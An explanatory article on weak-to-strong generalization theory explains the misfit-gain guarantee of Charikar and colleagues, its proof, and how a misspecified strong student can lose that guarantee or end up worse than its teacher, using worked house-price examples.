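# What happens to weak-to-strong guarantees when the strong model is misspecified

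## What do weak-to-strong guarantees promise, and what does it mean for the student to be misspecified?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model learns a task from a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. AI safety researchers study it because people may someday have to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check, with human feedback serving as the weak labels. Since 2024, theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, the strong model will outperform its supervisor, and by how much. The best-known guarantees assume that the strong model can represent the correct answer exactly. Statisticians call a model that cannot do this misspecified. If the strong model is misspecified, its gain over the supervisor can shrink or become a loss that more data does not fix.

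### The experiment behind the theorems

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, designed the experiment that later work builds on. It has three steps:

1. A small pretrained model trains on true labels for some task. This is the teacher.
2. The teacher labels new examples, and a much larger pretrained model, the student, trains on those labels alone.
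3. A second copy of the large model trains on true labels, to show what it could have done with perfect supervision. Burns and colleagues call its score the strong ceiling.

All three models then face a test set with known correct answers. The usual summary is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

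In one of their side experiments, on image classification, the teacher was an older model called AlexNet, which labelled 56.6% of test images correctly. The student reached 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 41.5%. A student can have a high PGR without being very accurate. A smaller student in the same experiment had a PGR of 57.8% because its ceiling was only 63.7%, but it labelled just 60.7% of images correctly.

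The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and results depended heavily on the task. On 22 standard language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even from very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, PGR ranged from near zero with the smallest teachers to above 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Some chess students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same model without finetuning. On reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer), PGR was about 10%. When the gap between teacher and student was widest, adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

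Those figures date from 2023, and the research group EleutherAI later found positive PGR on 21 language datasets with openly available models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods on one chat-preference task and got a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97. The improvement did not carry over reliably to other tasks and models. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, their second-best made coding performance worse, and a trial on a production model showed no statistically significant benefit.

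Burns and colleagues pointed out that a student that fits its teacher's labels perfectly will copy the mistakes too, for a PGR of zero. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) argues that a student can improve on its teacher because it may be unable to express, and therefore to copy, some of the teacher's mistakes. Much of the later theory follows this explanation. The paper's theorem guarantees that the student improves on the teacher by at least the amount by which it fails to fit the teacher's labels. However, a student may also be unable to express some of what the teacher gets right.

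### The definitions, in a town with four kinds of house

A toy example can define everything the theorem uses. Suppose every house in a town is either large or small and either central or remote, and all four combinations are equally common. Let u be +1 for a large house and −1 for a small one, and let v be +1 for a central house and −1 for a remote one. A formula such as 4u + v then predicts how far a house's price is above or below the town's average.

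The *target* f is the true price formula. The *teacher* g is the weak model's formula, here 4u + v. The *student class* C is the set of formulas that training can choose from. If the student's inputs include size but not location, its class contains only the multiples of u (2u, 4u, −u and so on).

The squared distance between two formulas h and k, written ‖h − k‖², is the squared difference between their predictions for each house, averaged over the houses. In this town it equals (difference in the u coefficients)² + (difference in the v coefficients)², which is Pythagoras's rule for points on a map. So we can draw each formula as a point, with its u coefficient measured eastwards and its v coefficient northwards. The student class is the east–west line through the origin, and the teacher is at 4 east, 1 north, just off that line.

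With squared loss and unlimited data, training on the teacher's labels moves the student to the point of C closest to the teacher. Finding this closest point is called *projection*. On the map, the perpendicular from the teacher to the line meets it at 4u. For any h, Ph is the member of C closest to h, and the *remainder* Qh = h − Ph is the part of h that C cannot express. Here the trained student is s = Pg = 4u, and the remainder is Qg = v.

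The remaining quantities are all distances on this map:

- *Risk* is a model's squared distance from the target.
- *Gain* is the teacher's risk minus the student's risk. A negative gain is *harm*.
- *Misfit* (M) is the squared distance between the student and the teacher's labels.
- *Approximation error* (A) is the lowest risk that any member of the class can reach, even with unlimited true labels.

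The true price in the town might depend only on size, with f = 2u, or on both size and location, with f = 2u + v.

| | f = 2u | f = 2u + v |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's risk (g = 4u + v) | 5 | 4 |
| Student's risk (s = 4u) | 4 | 5 |
| Gain | 1 | −1 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Approximation error A | 0 | 1 |

In the left column the target lies in the student class, so the problem is *realizable*, A is zero, and the gain equals the misfit. In the right column the target lies outside that class, so A is positive and the student is *misspecified*. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes the same distinction between the two terms. The labels, the student and the misfit are the same in both columns, so the training data cannot be used to tell the two cases apart. In both, the student dropped information about location that was in the labels, but this information was wrong in the left column and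 correct in the right.

Realizability also depends on which inputs occur. As *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) sets out, general learning theory allows a hypothesis to differ from the truth on inputs that never occur. If every large house in town were central and every small one remote, u and v would always agree. The formula 3u would then give every house the same price as 2u + v, so the size-only student would be realizable. If someone then built a large house on the outskirts, the student would become misspecified.

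The theorem also assumes that the class is *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The multiples of u form a convex class. For example, the average of 2u and 4u is 3u, which is another multiple of u. A class containing only 2u and 4u is not convex, because 3u is missing. Charikar and colleagues have in mind a common practical setup in which the pretrained network stays frozen and serves as a fixed *representation* (a list of features computed from each input), and training adjusts only a final linear layer, the *linear head*. All the linear heads on a frozen representation together form a convex class.

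Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, concede that the strong model's class may not be convex in most practical cases. Burns and colleagues finetuned whole networks in their main experiments, so the theorem does not strictly cover those experiments, although they saw qualitatively similar results when they trained only linear heads. Other bounds, such as those in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), need neither assumption, but they concern risk averaged over random draws of the trained models as well as over inputs.

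### Why a strong model can be misspecified

Theorists use "strong" in several ways. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier papers by the advantage they give the student: more representational capacity than the teacher, heavier or different regularization (penalties that keep a model simple), or an early stop to training. Here "stronger" means only that the student would have lower risk than the teacher if it trained on true labels, so a stronger student may still be unable to represent the truth. In the town where location matters, the size-only student trained on true prices would settle on 2u and have a risk of 1, against the teacher's 4. It is therefore the stronger model, even though it is misspecified and the teacher's labels harm it.

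In that town the cause is a missing feature: the teacher uses location, which the student's representation lacks. Large networks can have similar gaps. Charikar and colleagues pretrained an 8-layer network and a 2-layer network on synthetic tasks. With plentiful pretraining data, the 8-layer network was the better student. They then cut the data from ten tasks of 2,000 examples each to five tasks of 250. This time the 2-layer network learned the better representation, and the 8-layer student lost accuracy by training on the 2-layer network's labels. The loss roughly equaled the misfit, whereas the usual result is a gain of about that size. They concluded that "weak" and "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's representation, not to its expressive power alone.

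A representation can also contain the right information in a form that a linear head cannot use. When Burns and colleagues trained on true labels, linear heads on frozen language models averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of their benchmarks, while finetuning the whole model gave 82%. Some of that gap could reflect limited data or training details, but they took it as a sign that the best solution to most of these tasks is not fully linear in the model's final features. Misspecification is a property of the class of functions that training searches, and freezing more of the network shrinks that class. The same pretrained network can therefore be close to realizable under full finetuning and clearly misspecified with a linear head.

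The concept the student needs may also be missing from its pretraining. The usual explanation of weak-to-strong gains, which *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also discusses, is that weak labels draw out knowledge the student already has rather than teach it new capabilities. On this account, they can't supply a concept the student never learned. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students began to beat their teachers only after enough pretraining.

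In their mathematical model, a student with no pretraining also does worse than its teacher, even on true labels. Strictly speaking, that student is not misspecified, because its class contains the truth but gradient descent from a random start fails to find it. With a frozen representation, this distinction disappears, because no linear head can use a feature that pretraining never produced.

Burns and colleagues warned in 2023 that pretraining had probably exposed their student models to many of the test tasks, at least indirectly, and that superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit. If so, realizability was more likely to hold in their experiments than when humans supervise superhuman models, and their results may not extend as far to that case.

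### Three different ways to succeed

A claim that weak-to-strong training "worked" can mean that the student beat its own teacher, that it beat the best teacher available, or that it matched the student trained on true labels. The guarantee from Charikar and colleagues concerns the first. Li and Cai show that none of the three implies another in general, and they establish most of this with one example.

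Suppose u, z and v are independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, the target is ½u + v, and the student can represent u and z but not v. Trained on true labels, the student has a risk of 1, so it is stronger than either of two teachers, 2u + z + v with a risk of 3.25 and −2u + z − v with a risk of 11.25. Trained on the better teacher's labels, the student has a risk of 4.25, a harm of 1 relative to that teacher. Trained on the worse teacher's labels, it has a risk of 8.25, a gain of 3. Choosing the teacher with the larger gain therefore leaves the student with nearly twice the risk.

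Matching the student trained on true labels is no more reliable as a sign of success. In the town example, where f = 2u + v, a teacher of 2u + 1.5v weights size correctly but gives location too much weight, and its risk is 0.25. The student learns 2u, exactly what it would have learned from true prices. That is the best it can do, but its risk is 1, four times the teacher's.

When the labels come from a single teacher, a student that beats the best available teacher also beats the labels it trained on. This is not guaranteed when the labels are an average over several teachers. Suppose one teacher in the town uses 4u + v and another uses v alone. Each has a risk of 4, but their errors cancel, so the averaged labels are perfect. A student trained on them learns 2u and has a risk of 1, which is lower than either teacher's risk but higher than the labels' risk of 0.

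PGR captures two of these comparisons. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) separates them, treating whether the student beats its teacher as a yes-or-no question and using PGR to measure how much of the gap between teacher and ceiling the student recovers. But PGR assumes that the ceiling is above the teacher, and misspecification can put it below. If the teacher scores 80%, the student 75% and the ceiling 70%, PGR is −5 divided by −10, or 50%, even though the student scores five points below its teacher.

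## How do realizability and convexity produce the guarantee?

The guarantee comes from the geometry of a triangle whose corners are the teacher, the student and the target. Theorem 1 of Charikar and colleagues covers squared loss. It assumes that the student class C is convex, that C contains the target f, and that training finds s, the member of C closest to the teacher g. It follows that

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − ‖g − s‖²

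The student's risk is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

The theorem places no conditions on the teacher. Its errors can be random or systematic, it can have any architecture, and it doesn't have to belong to the student class. The misfit is easy to measure because it only compares the student with the labels it trained on. If the assumptions hold, a developer could train a student on weak labels, measure the misfit, and calculate a minimum improvement without any correct answers.

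### The proof

The argument is a standard one about projecting a point onto a convex set. Each assumption enters at a particular step, shown in italics.

1. Training projects the teacher onto the class. By *exact minimization*, no member of C is closer to the teacher than s is, so ‖g − h‖² ≥ ‖g − s‖² for every h in C.

2. Split the route from target to teacher at the student, g − f = (g − s) + (s − f), and expand the square:

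   ‖g − f‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² + 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩

   Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the average over inputs of a times b. The left side is the teacher's risk, and the first two terms on the right are the misfit and the student's risk. Rearranging gives

   gain = misfit + 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩

This holds for any three functions. The theorem is true exactly when the last term, the *cross term*, is zero or positive.

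3. Take a small step from the student towards the target, to h = s + t(f − s), with t between 0 and 1. This h is a weighted average of s and f. *Realizability* puts f in the class, and *convexity* then puts h in the class too.

4. Since h is in the class, *exact minimization* applies to it, and h cannot be closer to the teacher than s is. Expanding its squared distance from the teacher gives

   ‖g − h‖² = ‖g − s‖² + 2t⟨g − s, s − f⟩ + t²‖s − f‖²

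   so the last two terms must add up to at least zero.

5. Divide those two terms by t, which leaves 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩ + t‖s − f‖² ≥ 0. This holds for every t, however small. As t shrinks to zero the second part disappears, so the cross term cannot be negative.

The cross term can't be negative. If it were, a short enough step towards the target would bring the student closer to the teacher's labels, and training would already have moved the student that way. The triangle formed by the student, teacher and target therefore has an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student, so the squared distance from the teacher to the target is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

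Step 3 uses the convexity of a set of functions from input to prediction, so Charikar and colleagues verify that a convex set of heads on a frozen representation gives a convex set of such functions. Strictly, the proof only needs the start of the line segment from s to f to lie in the class. But nobody knows in advance where s and f will be, and assuming the whole class is convex covers every case.

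Exact minimization is the easiest of the three assumptions to relax. Mulgund and Pabbaraju, who extend the inequality to other losses, point out that a closest member exists and is unique when the class is convex and closed (it includes its own boundary). They also show that a student whose fit is nearly the best possible satisfies the inequality up to a small error. For squared loss, this follows from steps 3 to 5, which work for any member of the class in place of f, including an imperfectly trained student. If the student's squared distance from the teacher exceeds the minimum by δ, its squared distance from s is at most δ.

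The guarantee does not cover a procedure that deliberately avoids the best fit. In an example from Li and Cai, a learner that halves every prediction makes the student worse, even though the teacher is perfect and the target is in the class.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* does not need convexity or realizability because its bound keeps an error term whose sign Charikar and colleagues prove. That term vanishes when the student matches the average of all the teachers that could have led to it. This condition is very different from requiring the student to be the closest member of a class, and a developer with one teacher and one student cannot check it directly.

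### The proof in numbers

In the town from the previous section, the average product ⟨a, b⟩ of two arrows on the map is the product of their eastward parts plus the product of their northward parts. To illustrate the steps, take the realizable case again, where f = 2u, g = 4u + v, and a student that can learn any multiple of u settles on 4u.

Now suppose a developer caps the weight on size, so that the class contains only the multiples from 0 to 3u. This class is still convex and still contains the target. The point in it closest to the teacher is its eastern end, 3u.

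| | Any multiple of u | Multiples from 0 to 3u |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 4u | 3u |
| Teacher's risk | 5 | 5 |
| Student's risk | 4 | 1 |
| Misfit | 1 | 2 |
| Cross term | 0 | 2 |
| Gain | 1 | 4 |

In the right column, the arrow from student to teacher is 1 east and 1 north, and the arrow from target to student is 1 east. Their average product is 1, so the cross term is 2. A step with t = 0.1 moves the student from 3u to 2.9u and raises its squared distance from the teacher from 2 to 2.21, as step 4 requires. The theorem guarantees a gain of 2, but the actual gain is 4. The cap kept the student from copying some of the teacher's exaggeration of size, and the misfit accounts for only part of that benefit.

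In the left column, the gain equals the misfit exactly, as it does for every linear class that contains the target. Such a class has no boundary, so the student can move directly away from the target as well as towards it. Neither move can improve the fit, so the cross term must be zero. Li and Cai obtain the equality of gain and misfit as a special case of their more general formula.

If location does affect prices and f = 2u + v, the uncapped student still learns 4u, but the proof fails at step 3. A step of t = 0.1 from the student towards the target gives 3.8u + 0.1v. This formula is closer to the teacher than the student is (a squared distance of 0.85 instead of 1), so training would lead to it over 4u if the size-only class contained it, but the class does not. The cross term is −2, so a misfit of 1 gives a gain of −1.

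Charikar and colleagues describe misfit under realizability as always being "in the correct direction". In the proof, this means that the distance to the target never increases along the straight line from the teacher to the student. The theorem therefore holds whatever kind of mistakes the teacher makes. When the target lies outside the class, the direction of the misfit matters, and it can no longer be determined from the misfit's size.

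### A teacher inside the class is copied

If the teacher belongs to the student class, the closest member of the class is the teacher itself, so the student reproduces it exactly and both the misfit and the gain are zero. In the town, a teacher of 4u produces a student of 4u, and a teacher of −10u produces a student of −10u. The theorem remains true in both cases, but it guarantees only that the gain is at least zero.

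This limits the advantage of a more expressive student. If the student uses both size and location, its class contains every formula on the map, so realizability is certain whatever the true prices depend on. But when trained on 4u + v, this student learns 4u + v, which has a risk of 5 when f = 2u, whereas the size-only student had a risk of 4. More generally, adding features to a linear class that already contains the target can only reduce the misfit, and the gain with it, so the ideal class contains the target and as little as possible of the teacher's error.

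*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also makes the point that a student more expressive than its teacher copies the teacher's mistakes if it trains to convergence. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses a different analysis, based on how examples relate to their neighbours in the data, and also concludes that gains occur when the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes "without incurring additional error".

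On their language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues found that the student agreed with its teacher less often as the size gap between them grew. Although one might expect larger students to copy more, this result doesn't contradict the theorem. Networks of different sizes learn different representations, so the functions available to the larger one need not include the smaller one's. Finetuning on a limited set of labels may also stop well short of the closest possible fit. But the result does mean that model size is a poor guide to whether a teacher lies inside the student's class.

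### What Theorem 2 allows

Charikar and colleagues know that a real student will rarely represent the target exactly or see unlimited data. Their Theorem 2 keeps convexity and relaxes the other two assumptions. The best member of the class, Pf, may have a positive approximation error A, which they write as ε. The student minimizes its loss on n independent examples labelled by the teacher. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples,

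student's risk ≤ teacher's risk − misfit + O(√A) + O((K/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼)

K is a constant that measures the complexity of the class, and O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of", for small A and large n. The theorem also requires the outputs of all the functions involved to lie within a fixed range. An unrestricted linear head violates this because its weights can be arbitrarily large. Capping the weights fixes this if the inputs are also bounded, and the class remains convex.

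The √A term comes from a substitution. Theorem 1 no longer applies to f, which is outside the class, but it does apply to Pf, which is inside:

‖s − Pf‖² ≤ ‖g − Pf‖² − misfit

The two risks are squared distances from f, however, and f is a distance √A away from Pf. Charikar and colleagues correct for this with the triangle inequality, which says that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. They apply it once to the student and once to the teacher. With unlimited data, the result is

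student's risk ≤ teacher's risk − misfit + 2A + 2√A(‖s − Pf‖ + ‖g − f‖)

When A is small, √A is much larger than A. If A is 0.01, f is 0.1 away from Pf. A student 2 away from Pf has a squared distance of 4 from Pf, but its squared distance from f can be as high as 4.41, an increase of 41 times A.

Suppose location slightly affects prices, with f = 2u + 0.1v, and the student can learn any multiple of u. The approximation error is then 0.01. The three teachers in the table all give size a weight of 4 but give location different weights. All three produce the same student, 4u, which has a risk of 4.01.

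| Teacher | Teacher's risk | Misfit | Actual gain | Extra terms in the bound | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4u + v | 4.81 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 4u + 0.3v | 4.04 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.82 | none |
| 4u + 0.1v | 4.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.82 | none |

For the first teacher, the bound guarantees a gain, but only about a sixth of the actual one. For the other two, the extra terms are larger than the misfit, so the right-hand side of the bound exceeds the teacher's risk, and a student could satisfy the inequality and still be worse than its teacher. The third teacher's student is worse because the teacher weights location correctly and the student loses that information. The second teacher's student improves slightly, but the bound cannot be used to tell the two cases apart.

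The same thing happens whenever the misfit is of order √A or smaller. If all predictions lie between 0 and 1, no two functions are more than 1 apart, and the extra terms can reach 2A + 4√A. For an approximation error of 0.01, they can reach 0.42. Reducing this to about 0.04 requires an approximation error of 0.0001, a hundred times smaller. The extra terms are probably not negligible in practice either. Charikar and colleagues found that the teacher's risk minus the misfit was negative in a few of their molecular experiments. A squared error can't be negative, so the extra terms must make up the difference for the bound to hold.

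Part of the looseness comes from the triangle inequality, which assumes the worst direction both times we apply it. In a linear class, the line from Pf to f is perpendicular to the class, so the student's risk in the table rises only from 4 to 4.01. Li and Cai use this fact to derive an exact formula for linear classes. But a tighter bound would not help the third teacher's student, because its loss is not an artifact of the loose bound.

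The terms in n have a similar origin. A standard argument shows that the misfit of the student trained on n examples differs from that of the ideal student by at most order 1/√n. By the projection argument, the squared distance between the two students is also of that order, so the distance itself is of order n^−¼. Moving the student by that distance can change its risk by the same order. Halving the n^−¼ term takes sixteen times as many examples in the worst case, though real students may converge faster. More importantly for a misspecified student, extra weak labels reduce only the terms in n. They leave √A unchanged because the approximation error depends on the class and the target.

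### Gain plotted against misfit

Charikar and colleagues tested the theorems on synthetic data, where they could compute the true answers. The target representation was a 5-layer neural network with random weights that turned 8 input numbers into 16 features. Each task was a random linear head on those features. The teacher's representation was the 2-layer network from the previous section and the student's was the 8-layer one, both trained on the full pretraining data.

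They then drew 100 new tasks. For each one, they trained the teacher's linear head on 2,000 true labels, used it to label 2,000 fresh inputs, and trained the student's linear head only on those labels. They used another 2,000 inputs to estimate the teacher's risk, the student's risk and the misfit. They plotted each task as a point, with the misfit on the horizontal axis and the gain on the vertical axis.

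They ran this in three versions:

- In the realizable version, the student used the target representation itself, so some linear head on it matched the truth exactly.
- In one non-realizable version, the student used the 8-layer network it had learned in pretraining.
- In the other, Charikar and colleagues made both representations by adding random noise to the weights of the target network, five times as much for the teacher as for the student.

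In all three, the gain was more or less exactly equal to the misfit.

Theorem 1 alone allows points anywhere on or above the diagonal, where gain equals misfit. But the students here trained linear heads, and for a linear class that contains the target, the cross term is exactly zero. So the realizable plot had to follow the diagonal, apart from sampling and optimization errors. The plot mainly confirms that gradient descent on 2,000 examples came close enough to exact minimization for the theory to apply.

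The non-realizable plots are better evidence, because Theorem 2 doesn't force their points onto the line. Step 2 of the proof shows that, for any class, a point's height above or below the diagonal is its cross term. So these plots show that the cross term was small compared with the misfit. This could be because the student's representation was good enough to leave little approximation error, or because the part of the target that the student missed was nearly orthogonal to the part of the teacher's labels that it dropped. Either would keep the gain close to the misfit, and the plots can't distinguish between them.

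Both explanations depend on the student having the better representation. When Charikar and colleagues gave the better representation to the teacher instead, the trend in the plots reversed, as in the low-data experiment described earlier.

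## What does a misspecified student converge to?

A misspecified student still converges as its training data grow, approaching the member of its class closest to whatever produced its labels. Statisticians worked this out in the 1960s for models fitted to real observations. In weak-to-strong training, the teacher produces the labels, so the student approaches the member closest to the teacher, which may be far from the member closest to the truth.

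### The closest member of the class

*Maximum likelihood* fits a model by choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Its classical theory assumes that some choice of parameters correctly describes the process behind the data. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked whether the estimate still converges when no such choice exists, and whether the limit has any meaning. White credited the first work on the convergence question to Robert Berk, who took a Bayesian approach in 1966, and Peter Huber, who took a classical one in 1967.

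The answer uses the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how badly a model q describes data from a distribution p:

D(p‖q) = E[log p(y)] − E[log q(y)]

Here E is the average over data from p. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Its first term does not depend on the model, so the model with the smallest divergence gives the data the highest average log-probability, E[log q(y)]. Maximum likelihood picks the model with the highest average log-probability on the sample. As the sample grows, each model's sample average approaches E[log q(y)], and under mild conditions the estimate approaches the model with the smallest divergence.

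Suppose someone flips a fair coin, but the class contains only two models, one with a 0.4 chance of heads and one with a 0.7 chance. Their divergences from the fair coin are about 0.02 and 0.09, so the estimate settles on 0.4, and more flips only make that choice more certain.

When the student class does not contain the function that generated the labels, training with unlimited data converges to the closest function in the class. Statisticians call that function's parameters *pseudo-true*, and the function itself is the *pseudo-true target*.

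For squared loss, this is the projection from the earlier sections. If a model treats each label as its prediction plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², its average negative log-probability is

(average squared error) / 2σ² + ½ log(2πσ²)

With Gaussian noise of any fixed variance σ², maximum likelihood is equivalent to least squares, so the closest member of the model class in KL divergence is also the closest in squared distance. Cross-entropy training also minimizes a KL divergence, but the member that minimizes it may not be the closest in squared distance.

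If the model also estimates σ² from the data, the estimate converges to the average squared error that remains after fitting. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, call the resulting model "reliable" because it correctly estimates its own prediction error. In weak-to-strong training, however, that estimate is reliable only for predicting the teacher's labels. In the town example, the size-only student would estimate its squared error as 1, the misfit, but its risk is 4 or 5, depending on whether location affects prices.

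### Ties between members

The pseudo-true target is well defined only if one member is closest. *Revisiting the Misspecified Cramér-Rao Bound* (Khatib, Harel and colleagues, 2026) lists this first among the conditions for the standard theory. The others are technical. For example, the log-likelihood must be twice differentiable and must curve in every direction around the best parameters.

With squared loss, ties cannot occur in a closed convex class. If two different members h and k were equally close to the teacher, their midpoint would also belong to the class, and

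‖g − (h + k)/2‖² = ‖g − h‖² − ¼‖h − k‖²

The midpoint would therefore be closer than either, which is a contradiction. This result concerns functions, and different weights may still produce the same function. If a representation lists house size twice, a linear head can split its weight between the two copies in any proportion without changing the student's predictions.

Without convexity, different functions can tie for the best fit. Suppose the two coin models have chances of heads of 0.4 and 0.6, so they are equally far from a fair coin. Maximum likelihood picks 0.6 when heads are ahead and 0.4 when tails are ahead. In a long run of fair flips, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the estimate never settles.

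Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, replace the single limit with a *pseudo-true set* that contains all the minimizers. They study economic models that allow several outcomes in the same circumstances. In one example, two firms consider entering a market that can support only one, and the model does not specify which enters. If further assumptions make the model predict a single distribution, the set shrinks to White's single pseudo-true parameter.

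### How much the student varies around its target

With a finite number of labels, the student lands near its pseudo-true target rather than on it. For n independent examples, the variance of the fitted parameters is approximately

H⁻¹JH⁻¹ / n

H is the average curvature of the loss at the pseudo-true target. J is the average squared gradient there, which measures how much the gradient varies between examples. Statisticians call H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n the *sandwich variance* because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. When a likelihood model is correct, J equals H and the formula reduces to the textbook H⁻¹/n. When the model is misspecified, J and H can differ, and the textbook formula can then overstate or understate the uncertainty.

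*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) compared textbook and sandwich standard errors in a regression on homelessness across 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. For the share of land in industrial use, the textbook standard error was 0.32 and the sandwich one was 0.59. Using the sandwich error reduced the ratio of the coefficient to its standard error from 2.8, which most researchers would treat as strong evidence of a relationship, to 1.5. For median income, the textbook error was too large, at 0.19 compared with a sandwich error of 0.11.

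They also show that a misspecified estimate varies from sample to sample even if the labels contain no noise. This matters for weak labels, since a fixed teacher network often gives the same label every time it is given the same input. Suppose a student fits a multiple of u to 100 random houses labelled by 4u + v. Its coefficient is 4 plus the average of u × v over those houses. That average is zero across the town, but its standard deviation across such samples is 0.1. Two students trained on different samples will differ because the correlation between size and location varies slightly between samples. If the teacher were 4u, which the student can represent exactly, every sample would give a coefficient of 4. *Models as Approximations — Part II* (2016) extends this distinction between label noise and variation from the choice of inputs to regression methods beyond least squares.

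The sandwich formula corrects the estimate of the student's spread but does not change the point around which it spreads. White also used the relation between H and J to build tests for misspecification. With weak labels, such a test could show that the student class cannot express the teacher's labels, but a positive misfit already shows this. The test could not show whether the student class can express the truth.

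Even that comparison may be difficult for a student with many features. Buja and colleagues point to Enno Mammen's result that, in a regression with many inputs, the residuals tend to look the way the model assumes, whatever the true errors are like, so a diagnostic plot can look clean even when the model is misspecified.

### Two targets, one for true labels and one for weak labels

With true labels the student converges to Pf, and with the teacher's labels it converges to Pg. Write the teacher's error as e = g − f. For a linear class, projecting a sum gives the sum of the projections, so

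Pg − Pf = P(g − f) = Pe

The difference Pe is the *transmitted error*, the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent and copies. The rest, Qe, is the *filtered error*, which the student drops.

When f = 2u + v and g = 4u + v, the teacher's only error is to double the coefficient on size, so e = 2u. The size-only student can represent all of this error, so it learns 4u instead of 2u.

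The student's remaining error has two parts, which are at right angles for a linear class. By Pythagoras,

student's risk = A + ‖Pe‖²

The approximation error A arises because the student's model class is misspecified, so it would remain even if the student were trained on true labels. The transmitted error comes from training on wrong labels. In the example, the approximation error is 1 and the transmitted error is 4, for a total risk of 5.

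A teacher's risk does not determine how much of its error passes to the student. Two teachers, 4u + v and 2u + 3v, both have a risk of 4 in this town. The first gets size wrong and its student has a risk of 5, while the second gets location wrong and its student has a risk of 1, the lowest the class allows. Li and Cai prove more generally that if we know only the teacher's risk and A, the student's risk could be anything from A to A plus the teacher's risk.

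More weak labels reduce only the student's random variation around Pg. For a size-only student trained on n random houses in this town, the average risk is exactly 1 + 1/n with true labels and 5 + 1/n with labels from 4u + v.

| Number of labels | Average risk, true labels | Average risk, weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 5.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.0001 | 5.0001 |

Ten true labels help more here than any number of weak ones. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) draws the same distinction for ordinary regression, where the bias in estimating the best approximation disappears quickly as data accumulate, but the gap between that approximation and the truth remains.

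Some mistakes in weak labels average out. Buja and colleagues show that the best linear fit to noisy labels is also the best linear fit to their average at each input. If a human supervisor sometimes overprices a house and sometimes underprices an identical one by the same amount, these errors cancel with enough labels. But if the supervisor always overprices large houses, more labels make the student copy that pattern more precisely. The g in these formulas should therefore be the teacher's average label for each input, and e the systematic error that remains.

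A misspecified model can still give a correct answer to a narrower question. White notes in his abstract that the estimate "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". Khatib and colleagues give an example in which several instruments measure one quantity and one instrument's precision differs from the rest. A model that assumes equal precision is wrong, but its pseudo-true value for the quantity is the true one. Similarly, the student trained on true prices learns the correct effect of size, 2u, although it has no information about location. The student trained on 4u + v gets that effect wrong.

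### A bound for every closed convex class

The formula Pg − Pf = Pe requires the class to be linear. Suppose again that the developer caps the student's weight on size, so its class runs from 0 to 3u. With f = 2u + v and g = 4u + v, the student converges to 3u with weak labels and 2u with true ones. The difference is u, but projecting the teacher's error of 2u onto the capped class gives 2u.

However, a weaker result holds for any closed convex class. Projection never increases distances, so

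‖Pg − Pf‖ ≤ ‖g − f‖

The proof uses the inequality behind the weak-to-strong guarantee twice. With Pf in place of f, that inequality becomes

⟨g − Pg, Pg − Pf⟩ ≥ 0

The same argument with f and g swapped gives

⟨f − Pf, Pf − Pg⟩ ≥ 0

Adding these two inequalities and rearranging gives

⟨g − f, Pg − Pf⟩ ≥ ‖Pg − Pf‖²

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most ‖g − f‖ × ‖Pg − Pf‖. If ‖Pg − Pf‖ is zero, the bound holds automatically. Otherwise, dividing both sides by ‖Pg − Pf‖ proves it.

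This means that a small systematic error in the teacher cannot move the student's destination by a large amount. The distance between the two possible students is at most the square root of the teacher's risk. Adding the distance from Pf to the target gives a limit on the student's error:

student's risk ≤ (√A + √(teacher's risk))²

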